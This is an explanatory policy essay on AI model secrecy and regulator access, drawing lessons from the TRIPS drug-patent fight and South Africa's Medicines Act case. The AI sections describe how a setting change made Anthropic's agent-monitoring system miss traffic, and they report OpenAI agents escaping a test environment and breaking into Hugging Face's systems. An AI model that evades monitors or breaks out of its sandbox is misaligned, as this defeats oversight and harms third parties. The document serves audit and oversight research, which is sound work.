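# AI Model Secrecy and the Lessons of the TRIPS and Access-to-Medicines Fight

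## What does secrecy protect, and what does a regulator of AI need to see?

AI developers keep parts of their systems secret from competitors, researchers and governments, including the program code, the training data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. This secrecy makes it harder for governments to check whether the systems are safe or fair. Some governments are also constrained by their own trade agreements. Since the mid-2010s, a number of these agreements have included a source code clause, which bars governments from requiring foreign firms to hand over or open their software's source code. Industry groups want similar protection for weights.

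A comparable conflict over medicines took place a generation earlier. In 1994 the governments that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted TRIPS, an agreement that set minimum standards of intellectual property protection and obliged countries that had never granted patents on drugs to start doing so. Governments and campaigners then fought for about a decade to keep the power to protect public health. How much of their experience carries over to AI depends on what the law protects in each case. The fight over medicines was mostly about patents, while AI companies rely mostly on trade secrets.

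### Patents and trade secrets

A patent gives its holder a time-limited right to stop others from making or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing it. Merck's patent on efavirenz, an HIV drug from the 1990s, is a typical case. It describes the molecule's structure and ways of making it, and any chemist can read it. In return, Merck could keep rival manufacturers out of the market for a fixed term, which under TRIPS must last at least twenty years from the filing date. After that, anyone may make the drug. Drug companies still keep some know-how secret, namely the practical knowledge of how to run the process cheaply and cleanly at scale, though a competent generic manufacturer can usually work this out for a small molecule.

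A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. For example, the American company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and sells access to it over the internet, but publishes neither its weights nor a recipe from which someone else could train the same model. The protection has no set expiry date. However, Anthropic has no claim against a rival who reaches the same result independently, whereas a patent holder could stop that rival.

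Article 39 of TRIPS protects trade secrets, which it calls "undisclosed information". The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Burcu Kilic, a lawyer who earlier led research on access to medicines at the consumer group Public Citizen, recounts in *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024) that American negotiators wanted TRIPS to treat trade secrets as property but lost. The drafters instead put the rule under the law of unfair competition. An owner can therefore object when someone obtains the information in a manner "contrary to honest commercial practices", but does not have a patent holder's general right to exclude others. On that reading, a safety inspector who sees a secret under a lawful power and keeps it confidential does not violate Article 39.

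Kilic worries more about how trade secrecy is used in practice than about the text. Trade secrets mostly lack the well-defined exceptions that patents and copyright have, although a 2016 European Union directive makes some allowance for whistle-blowers and other legitimate interests. Firms now find it easy to assert secrecy over code, data sets and training material, and outsiders find it hard to dispute. A health ministry could read the efavirenz patent before deciding what to do about it, but an AI regulator cannot judge whether a secret matters to public safety until somebody lets the regulator see it.

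### How trade rules bind governments

WTO members promise one another, for example, to keep a tariff below a ceiling or to grant patents of a certain length. Exceptions in the agreements let a government depart from a promise on stated conditions, often to protect health or security. A government that invokes an exception generally has to show that its measure meets the conditions. TRIPS also leaves governments other powers, known as flexibilities. The most important is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a payment.

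Only states can bring a complaint at the WTO, so a drug or software company that thinks a foreign law breaks the rules has to persuade its own government to take up the case. The WTO's explainer calls disputes "essentially about broken promises". A panel hears the case, and a government that loses must change its law or negotiate compensation. If it does neither, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Retaliation can extend to other sectors or to obligations under another WTO agreement, and arbitrators cap its size. It is rare. The great majority of rulings have led to compliance, according to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025), though that record owes a good deal to the years when the system had a working court of appeal. In December 2019 the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new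 appointments, and from then on a losing government could stall a case by appealing to a body that could not hear it. Regional and bilateral trade agreements follow the same pattern of promises and exceptions, often with their own panels. The source code clauses are in these agreements rather than in TRIPS.

### What there is to inspect

An inspector who wanted to examine an AI system might ask for any of the following:

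- The source code, meaning the programs people wrote to prepare the data, train the model and run it. Code reveals design decisions, such as what the training rewarded and how a safety filter works. It does not contain what the model learned.
- The weights, often many billions of numbers, which training sets automatically. They hold the learned behaviour, but nobody can read it off them directly, and an inspector needs computers and special tools to get anything out.
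- The training data: the text, images and records from which the model learned.
- Internal test results and other records, such as safety evaluations, incident reports and logs of how the company's own staff use the model.
- The running model, as users meet it, with its standing instructions, filters and tools around the weights.

Companies publish little of this. Eight companies met none of the five training data indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose.

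### Three levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's access to an AI system come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguished black-box access, which only lets an auditor query the system, from white-box access to its internals, and added "outside-the-box" access to documents and records. Until then, as far as the public knew, voluntary audits of the leading proprietary models had consisted of black-box queries and some general documentation.

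Black-box access has the advantage of letting evaluators study the system people will use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that audits should have at least this much access, partly because the results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. For some purposes, an auditor needs little more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They had a simulated auditor estimate how far each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Given a reasonably large auditing model, more queries cut the auditor's error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs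 alone.

But the match with real behaviour holds only if the company passes on the model's real answers. In another experiment by the same researchers, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance at detecting the substitution, however many queries it made, but improved once it could see inside the model. These were toy models with five input features, so the exact figures matter less than the reason for them, which is that an auditor can't tell from a yes-or-no answer which input produced it. Casper and colleagues had raised a related worry that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them without fixing the flaw. They also pointed out that no finite list of queries can rule out a failure that only a rare input triggers.

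White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it handles an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further. Fine-tuning matters because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not necessarily remove the dangerous knowledge, and a little extra training can make that knowledge available again. Grey-box access gives a partial view, for example of the probabilities a model assigned to each possible next word.

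Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of white-box access with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. With black-box access, an auditor can collect examples in which a model does or does not flatter conservatives and liberals. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether the model's internal state registers the user's politics. If it does not, that is much better evidence than the examples that this kind of pandering will not occur.

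The quality of the evidence depends on the tools. Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies by four existing language models. A detector trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the models' hidden layers scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to more layers added almost nothing. Even with full access, the detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from its training data, and for some kinds more access made it worse, so an inspector who could see all the internals would still have no general lie detector.

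Outside-the-box access covers the code, the data and the documentation. Researchers who have searched widely used training sets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Documentation also lets outsiders test a company's claims. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received additional unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

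Some facts about an AI system can be found only from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to look at it. Questioning the model would not have uncovered this flaw, and METR thought it "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

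Later work considers how much time evaluators get separately from how deep their access is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. Evaluators with so little time tend to find only the obvious problems.

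### Who decides

For now, it is mostly up to companies whether outsiders can examine their most advanced AI systems, and access to internals and records is rare, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Companies sometimes grant extensive access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But companies can set the terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Companies cite trade secrets as a reason for such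 limits, but they also have reason to fear a bad result, as Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*.

A regulator that depends on consent can learn only what the company is willing to show. A government that wants to require access may lack the power under its own law. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the data sets behind high-risk systems, but to the source code only in limited circumstances. A rule that allows an investigation after suspected harm may not allow a check on every product before sale, which requires more of companies. Trade agreements can also restrict access, and a company's home government can press other governments not to require it, even where the agreements permit it.

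### Copying and inspecting

An AI regulator usually needs a right to inspect, like a drug inspector's, rather than a right to copy, like a compulsory licence. Once a government issues a compulsory licence for efavirenz, a manufacturer other than Merck may make the drug, and Merck loses sales. A drug inspector can examine Merck's plant and production records, and may learn a great deal, without Merck losing its market. The equivalent right for AI may be called regulator access, meaning the power of a public authority, or an evaluator it appoints, to examine a proprietary system and its records without publishing them.

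The two rights are harder to separate for AI than for a pill factory. The weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it has the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that, leaving resources aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system. Even an evaluator who sees just the model's word probabilities may be able to work out features of its design, such as its size.

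Casper and colleagues suggest a way to let auditors study a model's weights without being able to copy them, which they call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor writes whatever tests are necessary, the tests run on the developer's machines, and only the results come back. The researchers acknowledge that some information could still leak. A small sample of weights would be harmless to share, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the rest, and they want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

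The other method is to let the inspector examine the secret where it is kept. In patent suits in the federal court for Northern California, the opposing side reads source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office; no copies leave the room, and somebody logs every visit. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with restrictions like these, an evaluator inside an AI company could pose less risk to its secrets than its own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

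## How did drug patents become a matter of trade law?

Until the 1990s, governments could decide whether to grant patents on medicines. The main international treaty on patents, the Paris Convention of 1883, did not specify which inventions a country had to protect, for how long or with what exceptions. Many countries left drugs out. Others granted only process patents, which cover one way of making a drug, and refused product patents, which cover the drug itself however it is made. Not all of these countries were poor. Spain, Portugal and Greece did not complete the move to product patents on drugs until 1992, and Canada followed in 1993, as the American negotiator Catherine Field recalls in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a collection of memoirs by people who took part in the talks.

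### India's patent law of 1970

India used this freedom more fully than most. Under a 1911 law from British rule, it had granted both product and process patents on medicines, and imported drugs dominated the market at prices few Indians could afford. Local drug makers formed an association in 1961 and lobbied for a new law. The Patents Act of 1970, in force from April 1972, allowed only process patents on food, medicines and chemicals. A process patent on a medicine lasted seven years, half the usual term, and anyone could get an automatic licence to use it for a royalty of at most 4%. A. V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator for most of the later years of the trade talks, writes in Watal and Taubman's volume that the Act did not allow "a patent worth its salt" in these industries.

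Indian chemists then found their own ways of making drugs that had already proved safe and profitable abroad. The copies typically reached Indian pharmacies three to five years after the original went on sale elsewhere, at a fraction of the world price. Only 72 of the 653 new drugs launched worldwide between 1983 and 1997 reached the Indian market, though patent law did not block the rest. According to Ganesan, local firms did not think the others were worth selling. The Act made India a large supplier of generic medicines, but it did not lead to the discovery of new drugs for the diseases of India's poor.

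### From WIPO to the trade talks

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, handled patent treaties. Developing countries tried there to loosen the Paris Convention further, but failed. Their boldest demand was for exclusive compulsory licences, which would have let a competitor into the market and shut the patent's owner out. Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India in 1989 and 1990, counts the demand for exclusive licences among the reasons rich countries moved the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods from which the WTO grew. WIPO's treaties had no effective means of making a government comply. In GATT, a government that wanted stronger patents abroad could offer access to its own market in return, and could threaten to withdraw it.

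In 1978 the United States made its first proposal on the subject in GATT, a narrow code against counterfeit goods. By 1979 only the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, supported it. American ambitions grew as the country's manufacturers lost ground to foreign competitors. The dollar almost doubled in value between 1978 and 1985, which made their position worse. Adrian Otten, the GATT official who served as secretary to the TRIPS negotiating group, recalls that much of American industry came to blame its difficulties on weak protection of its inventions and brands abroad.

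Companies did much to turn this complaint into policy. In the early 1980s Edmund Pratt, the chief executive of Pfizer, chaired the main committee of business leaders that advised the president on trade, and John Opel of IBM led its work on intellectual property. In 1986 they founded the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies that included Merck and General Motors. It set out to win over business in Europe and Japan, whose governments were not yet pressing for a broad agreement. In June 1988 the committee and the leading European and Japanese business federations published a joint framework for intellectual property rules in GATT. *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (Watal, 2025) describes the industry text as very similar to what became TRIPS. Thomas Cottier, who led the Swiss team, agrees that it had a lasting influence and says that many of its formulations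 appeared in governments' own proposals.

### Pressure from Washington

American officials could also threaten trade sanctions. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 authorises the United States to retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unreasonable and harmful to its commerce. In 1984 Congress made clear that weak protection of intellectual property was such a practice. It also told the government to consider intellectual property when deciding which developing countries should get lower tariffs. A 1988 law added Special 301, which requires the US Trade Representative to identify countries that protect intellectual property inadequately. American officials used the resulting lists to decide which countries to press, and how hard.

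India was on the American priority watch list from 1989, and from 1991 to 1994 it was in the worst category, "Priority Foreign Country", mainly because it had no product patents on drugs. Its garment exporters, threatened with retaliation, asked why they should suffer for a dispute that had nothing to do with them. Brazil was already under American trade sanctions, partly because it did not patent medicines.

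### The Uruguay Round

GATT members opened a new round of trade talks at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986. The agenda included "trade-related aspects of intellectual property rights", wording vague enough for every member to accept. For more than two years, developing countries insisted that the wording covered little more than counterfeit goods, while the United States wanted rules on what countries must protect and how they must enforce those protections.

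In April 1989 the developing countries gave way. Ministers agreed to negotiate on standards and enforcement, and in return the talks would consider the public policy aims of national patent systems. They left open whether the result would belong in GATT. Ganesan attributes India's change of position to the first signs of a more open economic policy at home, the belief that other developing countries were about to concede, and American pressure, which he calls the "prime reason". A well-known Indian columnist called the day "Black Wednesday" and demanded the dismissal of the delegation's leader.

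Intellectual property was one part of a package that also covered farm goods, textiles and services, and the negotiators agreed that nothing would be final until everything was settled. Rich countries eventually promised to phase out their restrictions on textile imports by 2005. This was also the deadline for countries like India to introduce product patents on drugs, and Otten says the two dates were matched deliberately. Developing countries also hoped that binding dispute settlement would protect them from Section 301, because a government would need multilateral permission before it retaliated.

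The parts of the package were so closely linked that a failure in one could stop work in another. When the talks on agriculture collapsed at a ministerial meeting in Brussels in December 1990, the Argentine minister burst into the room where the TRIPS negotiators were still working and made them stop. A year later GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, circulated a complete draft of the package. "Down with Dunkel" appeared on walls in Delhi, but governments changed little in the part on intellectual property. In 1993 they limited compulsory licences on semiconductor technology, at American request. They also suspended non-violation complaints, in which a government objects that another country's lawful measure has taken away a benefit it expected. Ministers signed the package in April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995.

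### Coercion or exchange?

The political scientist Susan Sell concluded in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) that a dozen American corporations had in effect made law for the world. In *Information Feudalism* (2002), Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite argued that TRIPS did not meet the conditions of a democratic bargain, in which all affected interests have a voice, everyone knows the likely consequences and nobody coerces anybody else.

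The negotiators' memoirs support much of this. Ganesan's admission about American pressure is especially credible because it reflects poorly on his own government. Piragibe dos Santos Tarragô, Brazil's chief TRIPS negotiator, likewise writes that many countries became "more constructive" to avoid sanctions. Fourteen developing countries submitted a joint proposal in 1990, but staff of a UN agency had written most of it, and Watal remembers that no government took ownership of it. According to Tarragô, the chair noted the group's objections but dealt with them only after the rich countries had settled their own differences. Refusing to sign was hardly an option either, because the WTO came with a new version of GATT and a country that stayed out would have lost its existing trade rights.

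Other evidence fits better with the view that the agreement was an exchange. A Brazilian industry association expected patents on medicines and other chemicals to add more than $500 million to the country's import bill, and Brazil's negotiators used the concession to seek better terms in agriculture. By then, a new, more market-friendly government had already decided to change Brazil's patent law. India began broad economic reforms in 1991. The United States failed to get "pipeline protection", which would have given companies exclusive rights over drugs that already had patents elsewhere but were not yet on sale in the country concerned. The American drug industry complained bitterly about the long delay before it would benefit.

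The rules on compulsory licences are the best evidence of real negotiation. By late 1990 India was alone in resisting an American proposal to allow such licences only in a declared national emergency or to remedy a proven violation of competition law. But the United States did not want these limits to apply to use by governments. John Gero, the Canadian negotiator, explained to Watal that an American statute lets the federal government and its contractors use any patented invention, leaving the owner only a claim for compensation. Watal then drafted a single article that put government use and compulsory licences under the same conditions, so that any limit on the permitted grounds would also restrict American agencies. The European Communities, Canada and, to Watal's surprise, Japan accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation. The Americans gave up on limiting the grounds and instead sought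 exceptions to the conditions to accommodate their own law. Every WTO member can use these exceptions.

The memoirs have an obvious bias. *How 'Dialogue Of The Deaf' Produced A Sound Tool For Policy-Making* (Ungphakorn, 2015) lists the contributors' affiliations at the time, which were government delegations and the GATT secretariat. They were writing more than twenty years later about an agreement they had helped create, in a book the WTO published. No drug company or patients' group had a chapter. Even so, Watal's account of Article 31 is consistent with the proposals on record and with the final text, which lists no permitted grounds.

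Corporate lobbying and American threats best explain why drug patents became compulsory for countries that did not want them. Bargaining better explains the terms, including the powers that governments kept. The exchange was poor for India, which had few export interests to advance and did not always fill its existing textile quotas. Several negotiators point out that developing countries would have fared worse in one-to-one talks with Washington. That was a strong reason to sign only because the threat of such talks was real.

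### What governments promised

Article 27 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* requires members to make patents available for products and processes "in all fields of technology", provided the invention is new, involves an inventive step and is capable of industrial application. Members may not discriminate by field of technology, which ruled out a regime like India's for medicines. They also may not discriminate between imported and locally made products. The chair proposed this last rule as a compromise between governments that wanted to make patent holders manufacture locally and those that wanted to abolish such requirements. Whether the rule forbids local manufacturing requirements is still disputed, because the United States and Brazil settled the WTO case that would have tested it.

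Under TRIPS, a country may refuse a patent where it has to keep an invention off the market to protect health or morality. This is little use to a health ministry that wants the drug on the market at a lower price. Countries may also exclude methods of medical treatment, and plants and animals other than micro-organisms. TRIPS does not define "invention", and India later used this to refuse patents on minor variations of existing drugs. Watal says nobody foresaw this at the time.

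Article 28 of TRIPS lets the owner of a product patent block imports as well as local manufacture and sale, and Article 33 sets a minimum term of twenty years. A company usually applies for a patent well before regulators approve its drug, so it sells the drug under patent for less than the full term. The United States wanted longer terms to make up for regulatory delays and later won them in its bilateral agreements.

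Articles 65 and 66 gave governments time to comply. Rich countries had until 1996 and developing countries until 2000, with five more years for those that had to introduce product patents in a new field. The least-developed countries had until 2006 and could ask for more time. For drugs, however, Article 70 limited this delay. From 1 January 1995, countries without product patents had to accept applications and keep them until they could examine them, a system known as the mailbox. If a drug in the mailbox won marketing approval, its owner could receive exclusive rights to sell it for up to five years while the patent decision was pending. India lost two WTO disputes over its failure to set up this system properly.

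Economists expected the change to raise Indian drug prices sharply. A 2014 American study estimated an average increase of only 3 to 6 per cent, mostly on newer medicines. Watal thinks one reason may be that India's revised law let manufacturers already selling a drug with a patent application in the mailbox continue if they paid a reasonable royalty.

### What governments kept

Under Article 7, intellectual property should promote innovation and the spread of technology to the advantage of both producers and users. Article 8 allows members to adopt measures necessary to protect public health, "provided that such measures are consistent with the provisions of this Agreement". Article 8 therefore cannot excuse a measure that breaks another article. Ganesan knew this, but thought the two articles could still help a government defend its reading of an ambiguous rule.

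Article 30 allows limited exceptions to a patent, provided they do not unreasonably conflict with its normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests, taking account of the interests of others. Negotiators had tried to list the permitted exceptions, but each government wanted to add its own, so they settled for a general test. In 2000 a WTO panel upheld a Canadian rule that let generic manufacturers develop a copy and submit it for approval while the patent was still in force, so that they could start selling soon after it expired. Many countries have since adopted the same exception.

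Under Article 73, the security exception, a member need not disclose information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. India had asked for the right to refuse patents on nuclear material, but accepted this general exception instead.

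### Compulsory licences under Article 31

Article 31 of TRIPS covers compulsory licences, though it doesn't use that term. Its title is "Other Use Without Authorization of the Right Holder", and it applies both to licences for private firms and to use by governments. A government may authorise such use because prices are too high, because supplies are short, or for any other reason in its own law, as long as it meets the conditions in paragraphs (a) to (l). The licence only permits use of the patented invention. Article 31 does not oblige the owner to hand over unpublished know-how, which is covered by other rules.

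Paragraph (a) requires the authorities to consider each case "on its individual merits", so a government cannot issue a blanket licence for all medicines, as India had done. The wording came from the American delegation, which wanted to make it harder for other countries to issue licences while leaving its own government's practice unchanged.

Under (b), the would-be user must first try, for a reasonable period, to obtain a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms. A government may skip this step in a national emergency or other circumstances of extreme urgency, and when the use is public and non-commercial, such as supplying public hospitals. It must still inform the owner, who remains entitled to payment. An emergency removes only the duty to negotiate first. A country can issue a licence without one, although people have often misread this paragraph to require it.

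Paragraph (c) restricts the licence to the purpose for which the government granted it and contains the special limit on semiconductors. Paragraph (d) makes the licence non-exclusive, so the patent owner can keep selling in competition with the licensee. Developing countries thus gave up their demand for exclusive licences, which had helped to wreck the Paris Convention talks. Paragraph (e) bars the licensee from transferring the licence to another firm, except together with the business that uses it.

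Under Article 31(g) of TRIPS, the authorities must be able to end a compulsory licence once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist and are unlikely to recur, but they have to protect the licensee's legitimate interests. Without that protection, few firms would build a production line for a drug they might lose the right to sell within months.

Paragraph (h) requires that the owner receive "adequate remuneration", taking into account the economic value of the licence, but the article gives no rate. Canada had applied a uniform 4% royalty to drug licences in the 1980s, and India's law had capped royalties at the same rate, but Watal thought a fixed ceiling would be impossible to defend in the talks.

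Patent owners can challenge the legal validity of a licence under paragraph (i) and the payment under paragraph (j). Both challenges can be heard by a court or another independent higher authority. Australia secured the option of an authority other than a court, and Argentina had challenges under paragraph (i) limited to legal validity.

Paragraph (k) applies where a government has found, after a judicial or administrative process, that the patent owner broke competition rules. It removes the duty to negotiate first and the limit on exports, and it allows a lower payment. Paragraph (l) covers an invention that cannot be used without infringing an earlier patent. The second invention must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance, and the owner of the earlier patent is entitled to a licence to use the second in return.

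The condition that mattered most to countries without a drug industry is (f), which requires a compulsory licence to be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". Canada proposed the word "predominantly", which allows some exports. The agreement does not say how many, though lawyers commonly take the word to mean that more than half of the supply must be sold domestically. India or Brazil could license a local manufacturer to supply its own patients. A country with no such manufacturer would have to import, but a foreign supplier working under a compulsory licence would have to sell mainly in its own market. Article 31bis, added in 2017, now provides an exception. In 1994 this problem was still some years away, because Indian firms could go on copying most existing drugs without a licence. But from 2005 India too would have to grant patents on new drugs.

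## How did the AIDS crisis turn governments against the rules?

In 1996, a year after TRIPS took effect, researchers at the International AIDS Conference in Vancouver reported that combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, could turn a fatal infection into a chronic one. The patent holders charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011), a history by veterans of the campaign for cheaper drugs, reports that by 2000 only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV had treatment. UN agencies, academics and major donors had argued for spending money on prevention instead of treatment in poor countries, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*.

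### South Africa's Medicines Act

South Africa had more people with HIV than any other country, but the law that set it against the drug industry was meant to make all medicines cheaper, not just those for AIDS. The government elected in 1994 had inherited a private health sector that served a fifth of the population, most of them white, and accounted for four-fifths of health spending. Regulators under apartheid had checked that medicines were safe and effective but had no control over prices. In late 1997 parliament passed the law, an amendment to the Medicines Act, and President Nelson Mandela signed it.

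Mark Heywood's *Debunking 'Conglomo-talk'* (2001) reproduces the disputed clauses. Section 22F required pharmacists to supply a generic in place of a branded drug unless the patient or the prescriber refused. Section 22G created a committee to advise on a single published price for each medicine in the private sector. Section 15C let the health minister set conditions for the supply of more affordable medicines, including parallel imports. A parallel importer buys a company's own product in a country where it costs less and imports it without the company's permission.

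Section 15C was poorly drafted. It let the minister limit patent rights "notwithstanding anything to the contrary contained in the Patents Act", but only for medicines that the patent owner had put on the market or agreed to have sold. That condition suggests the clause covered only parallel imports, but the drug companies and American officials read it as a power to set patents aside.

### Pressure from the United States

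In February 1999 the US State Department reported to Congress on its efforts to get section 15C withdrawn. James Love (1999), who ran the Consumer Project on Technology, an American advocacy group, published the report that April under the heading *US State Dept on bullying S Africa over essential medicines law*. American diplomats had lobbied the parliamentary committee before the law passed. In April 1998 the United States put South Africa on its Special 301 watch list, and in June it held back lower tariffs on four South African exports. Vice President Al Gore made drug patents central to his talks with Deputy President Thabo Mbeki that August. When South African officials asked Washington to persuade the drug companies to drop a lawsuit against the Act, American agencies declined, partly because this might weaken the companies' leverage.

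The department also admitted that South Africa had not yet allowed any parallel imports of American companies' patented drugs or suspended any patents. It acknowledged that the American government's lawyers accepted that WTO panels could not hear disputes over parallel imports, because TRIPS excludes them. The United States never brought a WTO case against South Africa. It applied one-to-one pressure instead, which developing countries had hoped to escape by signing TRIPS.

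The Clinton administration backed down in its dispute with South Africa over drug patents in September 1999. AIDS activists had spent the summer disrupting Gore's presidential campaign, and *Aids Drugs for Africa*, a campaigner's account by Weissman, credits them with the reversal. An American trade official told The New York Times (1999) that the administration could back down because South Africa had now promised in a letter to keep to the WTO's conditions. But South African officials had said since early 1998 that they did not intend to override patents, and the State Department had considered this insufficient. American politics had changed more than South Africa's position, which supports Weissman's explanation.

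In May 2000 President Bill Clinton made the concession general policy with Executive Order 13155, *Access to HIV/AIDS Pharmaceuticals and Medical Technologies* (2000). The order barred American officials from seeking, "through negotiation or otherwise", to change a sub-Saharan African country's intellectual property law if that law promoted access to HIV drugs and was consistent with TRIPS. Congress had dropped a similar provision from a trade bill almost a week earlier, as California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* reported.

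The order covered only one disease and one region, so Brazil, India and Thailand gained nothing. American officials could still judge whether a law was consistent with TRIPS, raise concerns with the government in question and take it to the WTO. Nobody could enforce the order in court. But it did remove the threat of unilateral sanctions under Section 301, which had been the main American weapon against South Africa. George W. Bush's administration kept this approach and told WTO members in February 2001 that it would not object if they used the flexibilities in TRIPS to deal with major health crises.

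### The case in Pretoria

The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers' Association of South Africa and about forty companies, most of them multinationals, had sued in February 1998, and the Act could not take effect while the case was pending. They argued that it violated the property rights in South Africa's new constitution and breached TRIPS. The case barely moved for almost three years, as the health ministry was slow to answer the companies' papers and the companies readily agreed to postponements. One health specialist told Heywood that the delay to generic substitution alone may have been worth one to two million rand a day to the industry.

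The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a South African group founded in December 1998 to demand treatment for people with HIV, broke the deadlock. In October 2000 its chairman, Zackie Achmat, openly imported 5,000 tablets of a generic antifungal drug from Thailand to show how much less it cost than Pfizer's version. In January 2001, after learning that the court would hear the companies' case in March, TAC applied to join as *amicus curiae*, an outsider whom a court allows to present arguments. Heywood headed the AIDS Law Project, which represented TAC, so his account comes from the winning side, though he quotes the companies' papers at length.

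The companies refused consent. Their lawyer wrote that the issues before the court were constitutional and did not relate particularly to AIDS medicines. TAC could disprove this largely with facts the companies were unlikely to contest. They would hardly deny that their own drugs worked, and official surveys estimated that about 4.7 million South Africans had HIV. If both points stood, the remaining obstacle to treatment was price, which the Act was meant to lower. TAC added sworn statements from twelve people living with or affected by HIV, and from doctors who treated HIV patients. Its main witness was an official of the country's largest trade union federation, whose members could protest in large numbers.

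The hearing opened on 5 March 2001, with demonstrations in thirty cities around the world. The next day Judge Bernard Ngoepe admitted TAC to the case. The companies' counsel had first said that TAC had nothing new to add. They then asked for at least four months to answer its case, but the judge gave them three weeks.

The companies' answer harmed them further. To show that the Act was unnecessary, they described the discounts they had offered the South African government, which had repeatedly denied receiving any concrete offer. TAC now knew what prices the companies could accept and demanded the same prices for private patients. According to Heywood, the monthly cost of triple therapy in South Africa fell from about 3,000 to 1,500 rand during the weeks of TAC's involvement.

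TAC's case also had a weak point. Its lawyers knew that section 15C was too vague, and they told the judge that they would not try to justify it on other grounds if it failed the basic test of rationality. They suggested that the court could instead read it as covering only parallel imports. The government said much the same in its final argument.

The judge never ruled on the question. When the hearing resumed on 18 April, the companies were divided, and the next day they withdrew and agreed to pay the government's costs. In return, South Africa promised to apply the Act in line with WTO rules. California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa* quotes the Wall Street Journal as pointing out that the government had offered this promise for years and the industry had always called it inadequate.

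The withdrawal left no judgment for other countries to cite. Within hours, the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, said the government did not plan to provide antiretrovirals, a position strongly influenced by President Mbeki's doubts about the science of AIDS. SECTION27's *Taking on Goliath* notes that the amended Act did not take effect until seven years after Mandela signed it.

### The price collapse

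*Accessing ARVs* (Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues, 2001), a report for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, tracked the lowest price worldwide for a combination of stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine. In mid-2000 the brand-name version cost $10,439 per patient a year and a Brazilian generic cost $2,767. By August 2001 the brand price was $712, and the Indian firm Ranbaxy was offering the combination for $287. Hardly anyone in Africa could pay the starting price, which was roughly the American one, so the fall mattered less to existing patients than to governments and donors deciding whether mass treatment was possible.

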